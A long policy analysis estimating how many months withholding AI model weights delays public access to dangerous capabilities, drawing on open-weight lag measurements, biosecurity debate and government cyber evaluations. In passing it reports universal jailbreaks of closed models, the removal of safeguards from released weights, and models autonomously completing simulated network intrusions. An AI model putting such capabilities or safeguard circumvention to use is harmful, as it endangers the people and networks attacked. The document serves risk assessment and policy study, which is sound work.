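# How much time does withholding AI model weights buy? The evidence from open-weight lag, distillation and leaks

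## What withholding weights is meant to achieve, and what has to be estimated

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, store what they learn in training as numbers called weights. A leading model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls.

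A developer that keeps a model's weights private can also restrict access, offering the model only to selected users. A closed model on general sale, by contrast, still gives the public most of its capabilities, minus whatever the developer's safeguards block. Those safeguards are imperfect. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any topic) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developer of a closed model can at least fix such flaws when it learns of them.

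Companies have commercial reasons for keeping weights private. The safety reason is to delay the point at which anyone can download a dangerous capability. One can estimate that delay in months, though people who argue about open weights often leave it vague or quote a different number that is easier to measure.

A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off published weights, because copies persist on private machines and people pass them on. Users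 can also remove the safeguards that the developer built in. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that on release a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Supporters of open weights accept much of this. In July 2026, when a possible US crackdown on Chinese open-weight models alarmed the industry, Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed it. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control, but still ask governments not to prohibit them.

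### The dispute over biological weapons

The worry is greatest for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that publishing the weights of advanced models would spread enough knowledge to acquire pandemic agents, however strong the safeguards at the time of release. But Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information from a model is only a small part of what an attack requires, and that attackers face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

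Those who want dangerous models held back argue that defenders need time to prepare. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei fears that capable models could let biological attackers move quickly with widely available materials, while defence against a pandemic agent takes several years even when it goes well. He wants mandatory testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models. UK AISI, writing about cyberattacks, treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed systems have a chance to act before the same capability is available without the safeguards. The Next Web reports Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a criminal group can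 change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, take the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that the public is "at most a few months, not years" behind the frontier, meaning the best capability that any publicly known model has reached. If restriction buys no more than that, they reason, governments should focus on the later steps of an attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for weaknesses in these controls. Such measures work whether or not an attacker had help from AI. They also warn that governments would have to make restriction ever more intrusive to keep it working, and that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it.

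Others had reached parts of this position earlier. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared the problem to the atomic bomb, where governments control refined uranium but not physics textbooks. The analogy holds only to the extent that materials, rather than know-how, are the main obstacle to a biological weapon, which 1a3orn raised as a possibility to investigate. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued for looking beyond the models because controlling how AI systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

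Evidence for the premise also comes from people who do want strong safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether 52 models would decline dangerous biological requests, and the best open-weight model declined fewer than half. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* judges that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models follow about four months later.

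The two camps agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help in the short run. Guerra's team at RAND wants managed access to models combined with control of materials, backed by early detection and rapid response. The camps still disagree about how much a few months is worth, which depends largely on the defence in question. DNA screening is a useful test case because people on both sides favour it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, sets a target of 2030 for getting more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. IFP's modelling suggests that going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, because a determined buyer goes to a provider that doesn't screen, and that screening improves quickly only once coverage passes 50 or 60%. A six-month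 delay would not cover a programme of that length, but it could matter a great deal if the programme were five months from finished when the dangerous model appeared. Alongside controls on materials, IFP argues for delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities while defences catch up.

### Delay, lag and the time defenders can use

Any estimate has to fix the capability first. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates frontier targets, which move with the best model of the day, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. Misuse is a matter of fixed capabilities, because a model that can do the dangerous thing stays dangerous after a better one comes out. Call one such capability c. For a given developer, the delay from withholding is then:

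**delay(c) = (date c becomes freely downloadable if the developer withholds) − (date c becomes freely downloadable if the developer releases)**

Both dates refer to the first download from any source, including other companies. Only one of the two dates can occur, so at least one is always an estimate. The delay is zero if an equally capable model is already downloadable, which a developer can check. When OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared a deliberately worst-case version with existing open and closed models in biology and cybersecurity. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The comparison with open-weight models is the one that matters for the delay, because an attacker could have downloaded those anyway.

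The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching c and an open-weight model reaching it. UK AISI recently put it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. People often quote the lag as though it were the delay. The two are sometimes equal, but a case with two developers shows how they can differ.

Suppose developer A reaches c in January and developer B reaches it in May. Both keep their weights private, but each would otherwise have published them the day it reached c. A third company releases the first open-weight model with c in September.

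- The lag is eight months, from January to September.
- B's decision to withhold bought four months, from May to September, since B had nothing to release before May.
- A's decision bought eight months, but only because B withheld too. Had B published in May, A's restraint would have been worth four.

The lag describes the whole field, so it does not directly measure the delay caused by one developer's decision to withhold. If a developer withheld its weights, and would not otherwise have published them before the first closed model with c appeared, the lag is an upper limit on the delay. How far the delay falls below that limit depends on what other developers do.

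A third number, the score gap, is the difference in benchmark score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. It is the easiest of the three to read off a league table, but converting it into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best closed model gains 12 points a year and open-weight models follow the same path six months behind. The score gap is 6 points. If progress then doubles to 24 points a year and open-weight models stay six months behind, the gap settles at 12 points. A widening score gap may therefore mean only that both closed and open-weight models are improving faster.

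A steady lag also does not accumulate. With a lag of six months, a capability that first appears in January 2027 becomes downloadable in July 2027, and one that first appears in January 2030 becomes downloadable in July 2030. Despite three years of withholding in between, the later capability is delayed no longer than the earlier one. A country that needs four years to build its screening system therefore cannot get that time by adding up half-year delays on eight successive models.

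Defenders care about the time between learning of c and c becoming downloadable, which can be shorter or longer than the lag. If a company uses a model internally for three months before telling anyone, defenders lose three months of preparation time. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the forecaster Eli Lifland's concern that delaying public access while allowing internal use could leave society with less warning and less time to adapt.

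If defenders learn of c on the same day whether or not the developer releases the weights, withholding gives them extra time equal to the delay. The signatories of the July letter would question that assumption. They hold that open weights let a broad community of researchers examine a model's behaviour and develop safeguards, which would mean that release also speeds up the defence. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The formula cannot settle this disagreement because it only counts months, and someone who believes that defenders work much better with open weights will value each withheld month less.

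Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. She rejects trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for good, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls steeply once a model has reached it. But she considers it valuable that developers now keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, because the delay leaves time for defensive measures. Her examples for biology include DNA screening, vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an attempt to use one such period. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if the necessary defences are too hard to put in place.

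The start and end of the buffer are less clearly defined than those of the delay. Toner would lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability and by forecasting capabilities better, so that preparation can begin before a model fully has the capability. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, based on OpenAI's statement that its models were close to doing so. The end is less clear because a capability may be downloadable well before it is cheap to run. Toner writes that a couple of years often pass between a task needing a world-class computing cluster and its running on a high-end gaming chip. Ending the buffer at the first download is therefore the cautious choice, since it assumes an attacker who can afford the hardware immediately.

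### The steps of an estimate

Only the open-weight lag can be measured directly, so estimating the delay from withholding weights means starting with that lag and correcting it.

1. Measure the lag on general tests of capability, where there are many models and many dates.
2. Check it in the dangerous domain. Open-weight models might follow closely in programming and less closely in virology, or the other way round.
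3. Test the result on past cases in which a developer withheld a model and others later published an equal one.
4. Allow for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A closed model on general sale can speed up its own followers in this way, so restricted access may buy more time than private weights alone.
5. Allow for leaks, in which weights become publicly downloadable against the developer's wishes. Theft by a party that keeps the weights for itself leaves the public date where it was, but for that party the delay is over.
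6. Allow for other developers, whose decisions can cut the delay to a fraction of the lag, as B's could for A.

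## Measuring how many months open-weight models trail

Estimates of the open-weight lag published in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day method

The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The index combines many benchmarks because leading models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, while older models get nearly everything wrong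 on a new one.

The calculation has five steps.

1. Pick a day between 1 January and 28 May 2026 and find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then.
2. List the models that had held the overall record up to that day, with the date on which each took it.
3. Test whether each past record holder is significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for the chosen day.
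5. Repeat this for every day in the period and take the average.

Step 3 needs a statistical test because ECI scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI uses bootstrapping. It draws benchmark results at random from the full set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's ECI from the new set, and repeats the whole process. If the open-weight model beats a past record holder in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

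Both scores in a comparison come from the same sample, so a sample that happens to raise the scores of all strong models raises both and tends to preserve their order. Readers therefore can't run the test just by comparing the published confidence intervals. The interval for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the interval for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro is 150.8 to 161.4. The two overlap for most of their length, but much of that width may come from uncertainty that both models share.

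The 5% rule favors open-weight models. An open-weight model that comes out ahead in only 60 of 1,000 samples still counts as level with the closed model. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's best-estimate ECI to be higher than the closed model's, Epoch AI gets a lag of six months instead of four. Noisier benchmark results also shorten the lag measured under the 5% rule, even if the models are the same, because fewer differences are significant. Six months is the better estimate of how long open-weight models actually took to draw level.

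Converting the score gap to months gives a rough check. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 ECI points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, and the interval runs from six months to a little over nine. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, also a gain of about 8 points. The score gap therefore fits the strict rule better than the headline.

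In October 2025 Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate covered a much longer period, starting in January 2023, and used a different method, averaging the horizontal distance between the lines for the overall and open-weight frontiers. It also counted ties as catching up. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126 and so counted as having caught up after about 14 months. The lag varied widely around the average. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the interval is wide and the method changed, the move from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

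Older estimates were higher. Epoch AI later recalled that its 2024 estimate for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months, a range whose midpoint is a little over a year. In early 2025 Epoch AI also published score gaps, which don't give a lag in months by themselves. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on hard mathematics problems (Epoch AI).

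### One release, three lags

Kimi K2.6 shows how much depends on the rule for catching up. These are scores from Epoch AI's table of May 2026:

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 |
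| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

If we measure the lag from the date the frontier first exceeded K2.6's score of 151.60, it is five months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored below that, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored above it.

Another way to measure the lag is to fix a level, such as 150, and count the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.5 fell short in January 2026, but K2.6 reached it in April, a lag of a little over eight months.

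Epoch AI's 5% rule could give a third estimate. K2.6 scores 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 2.6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. If the bootstrap counted K2.6 as tied with both, the lag would be measured from Claude Opus 4.6 and would be about two and a half months.

The delay from withholding is defined for a fixed capability, so the lag should be measured at a fixed level. But the frontier rises in steps, one for each major release, so a small change in the level can change the lag by months. On these scores, a capability that needs an ECI of 150 stayed closed for more than eight months, and one that needs 150.5 stayed closed for five. Nobody knows the ECI at which a model becomes dangerous in biology, or whether there is such a level, so an estimator should average over many levels.

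The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day between open-weight releases. Under the at-or-below rule, K2.6 trailed by 5 months when it came out, and if no better open-weight model followed, it would have trailed by 6.3 months on 28 May. Epoch AI averages over all the days in its period, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the lag of each record-setting open-weight model on its release day, when it is shortest. It counts from when the first closed model reached an equal or higher score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. This gives 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Open-weight models have set a new record on that index roughly every two months, so averaging over all days would probably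 add about a month. The rest of the difference from other estimates must come from the index itself.

### Levels already crossed and levels still closed

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, provides an early example of the fixed-level method, which gives a separate lag for each level of accuracy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on these tasks. By August 2025, 11 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, they had still not matched o1. They had matched it on the ECI, where Epoch AI gives Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 of July 2025 a score of 145.8, against 142.8 for o1. A general index can therefore show that open-weight models have caught up while they still trail on a particular skill.

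A larger analysis in 2026 applied the same method to 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 crossings, mostly at steps of five percentage points. Nine of the benchmarks were public and eight were private, meaning that their questions are unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Few benchmarks include every important model, so the analysts excluded a crossing if an untested model would probably have reached that score first. They left most of these judgements to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

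When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, an analyst has to decide whether to assign the lag to the date the closed model was released or the date the open model matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched some of its benchmark results 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The analyst can assign the 4.3 months to January as a backward-looking lag, which is the age of the closed performance that R1 had just matched, or to September as a forward-looking lag, which is how long a capability that was new then would remain closed.

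A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward-looking lag, but recent data understate it because the longest gaps are the most likely to be missing. Suppose closed models reach four new levels in January, and open-weight models will reach them after 3, 5, 8 and 11 months. The true average is 6.75 months, but an analyst who looks in July sees only the two finished gaps, of 3 and 5 months, and reports an average of 4. The 2026 analysis used backward-looking lags to avoid this problem, since every gap that closes in a given month has a known length. Unfinished gaps are still useful as lower bounds, as with the 11 months on WeirdML.

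The backward-looking lag is a good forecast only if the lag is steady, and the evidence about its trend conflicts. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has since grown on both public and private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, conclude instead that the lag has shrunk. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks to suit each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. That time has roughly halved from one era to the next. For models that reason at length before answering, an updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

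Three eras are too few to establish a halving of the lag, particularly when the analysts choose where each era begins and which models to compare. Single releases also change the result substantially. The widest lag on the Artificial Analysis index is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, only a month before the smallest lag in the 17-benchmark analysis. Without a clear trend, it seems safest to assume that the lag will stay the same, give or take a few months for the next release.

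### CAISI's estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI borrows its method from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. The method, item response theory, treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

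**P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a grid of successes and failures, in this case from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with five subject areas weighted equally. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To get a lag in months, CAISI compares the open-weight model's ability with those of earlier US models and uses their release dates.

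DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of about two months, since they put V4 Pro on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The results for individual benchmarks show where the other six months come from:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
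| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | no | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the public tests, but 16 and 17 points behind on the two tests with unpublished questions.

*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the news site The Decoder, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It objects that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, since outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The Artificial Analysis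 index is a weak rebuttal because it draws on public tests such as GPQA, where V4 Pro does best. CAISI also describes the US lead as tending to be roughly eight months, which sounds more like a steady gap than a growing one.

CAISI's next major result makes a political motive seem less likely, because an agency determined to show China falling further behind would hardly have reported a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and placed it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The developer's claim was again more flattering than CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

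A more basic limitation is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which is misleading for a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model beat the three-month-old GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics, 93% to 92%. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56%, well behind the 67% of Claude Opus 4, which was already more than five months old when K2 Thinking came out. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, rather than open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but they would differ more if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

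### Which way the errors push

Training to public tests makes the lag look too short. Developers can raise their score on a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. The effect appears to be large. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is six months longer by CAISI's figures than by its developer's. Even mixed sets of tests can mislead. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on a composite built by Cloutier and colleagues, who still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

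Closed models that nobody outside the company can test also make the lag look shorter than it is. Every estimate here starts at a model's release, but the developer has the capability earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had Claude Mythos for about 114 days before it released Fable. Counting from the end of training would add four to seven months in these cases. Those months count as delay from withholding the weights only if the developer would have published them before launching the closed service.

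Other errors make the lag look too long. People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to a hosting company that promises not to keep them, rather than to the Chinese developer. Some hosts run the model with small errors that lower its score and can be hard to detect. This probably explains part of the difference between public and private results, but it cannot explain V4 Pro's low score on PortBench, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model itself.

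Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, has the same effect when it lowers open-weight models' scores more than those of closed models. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. On OTIS-AIME, where GLM-5.2 scored 99%, a loss of that size would move it from well above Opus 4.6 to about level or below. When most strong models score above 90%, a poorly chosen prompt can shift the apparent lag by months.

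Contamination can help closed models too, even on tests that count as private. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI requires sending the questions to its developer. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, they reached each level earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag of 8 to 10 months measured on private tests is too long. Benchmarks that test more closed models than open ones also tend to overstate the lag, because a larger group has more chances of a lucky high score.

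Finally, an index can leave out the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI score in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, although DeepSeek had released it a month before the period ended. Epoch AI had the same problem in October 2025 and warned that the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was.

The two largest errors, training to public tests and the generous rule for ties, both make Epoch AI's estimate of four months too low. The strict version of its method gives six months, the score gap converts to about seven, and CAISI's two results are six and eight. The private benchmarks give 8 to 10, but several errors push those figures up. For general capability, six to eight months is a better starting figure than four, though ten would not be surprising for a skill that developers have had little chance to train their models on.

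Later results fit this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the institute's work through October 2026, has no general estimate newer than May's, but it includes narrower results. A September test measures how well models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to an October estimate.

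### When frontier performance fits on a gaming computer

The open-weight models that first match a frontier model are usually too large for a home computer. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming chip, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That lag is shorter than the couple of years Toner suggests. Epoch AI says the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

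Epoch AI measured a three-month lag for open-weight models of any size that autumn. Models that could run on a gaming chip lagged by perhaps three to nine months more. This extra lag mainly delays people who cannot afford to rent data-centre chips, or who fear that a hosting company would notice what they were doing.

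## Checking the lag in cyber and biological capabilities

Six to eight months is a reasonable starting estimate of the lag in general capability, but developers that withhold weights for safety reasons usually worry about narrower capabilities, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. General indexes barely test for either. For example, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the organization's general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

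The lag in a dangerous field could be shorter than the general lag if open-weight developers work hard on that field. Customers pay for programming skill, which probably carries over to attacking software. Chinese labs are also tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In biology the lag could be longer, because fewer customers want help with virology than with programming, and a developer that fears misuse can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the British institute's tests, mentions early evidence that such filtering can stop a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones. Nobody yet knows how well it works in practice.

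Measuring the lag in a dangerous field requires giving open-weight and closed models the same test in that field and comparing their release dates. Government institutes have done this for cyberattacks, but in biology there is very little to compare.

### UK AISI's cyber study

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks. One part used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 three to ten years, and eight at least ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

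The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the institute averaged the number of steps completed.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
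| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI's headline lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but is too short for V4 Pro on the network attack. V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new.

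CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model to be level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, which makes the lag four months. That is shorter than the six-month lag CAISI found for the model's overall capabilities.

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its newer estimate of four to seven months suggests the lag has narrowed, but it is based on two models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The closed models they matched all came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability UK AISI had seen. The institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.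 And it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from the cyber results, so the estimate can't be used for biology.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro never completed the attack, but it was also cheaper on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, costing $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ. Still, in this field a capability can become cheap at almost the same time as it becomes downloadable, without the couple of years that Toner describes.

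### Kimi K3 on harder tests

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two government institutes tested it between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

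K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in that it had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route through it.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often K3 would succeed over many. A model with a true success rate of 2% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would succeed exactly once about 12% of the time. Four closed models had also completed the attack in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. K3 is probably less reliable than those two, but ten attempts are too few to tell by how much.

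K3 did worse on exploits, which are working methods of turning a software flaw into an attack. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets with each across 16 capabilities. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

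The institutes did not convert these results into months, and any conversion would depend on the capability. The release of K3's weights let people download a model that could, at least occasionally, complete an attack on a weakly defended network. But K3 had not managed to turn flaws in a modern browser into full code execution, so the lag on that capability behind the first closed model to achieve it was still growing.

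### How one model can look both close and far behind

Two models that are almost equally reliable on single steps could differ widely in how often they complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right, with the same chance of success each time. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps will complete the attack in 52% of attempts. At 95% per step it will complete 19%, and at 90% only 3%.

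Real steps also differ in difficulty. TechInformed points out that the later steps in "The Last Ones" need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model can progress quickly and then stall. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI cannot tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the necessary hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

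Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for cyber risks, found the same pattern. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model overall in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero. A zero therefore cannot show how far behind a model is, because a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that makes no progress.

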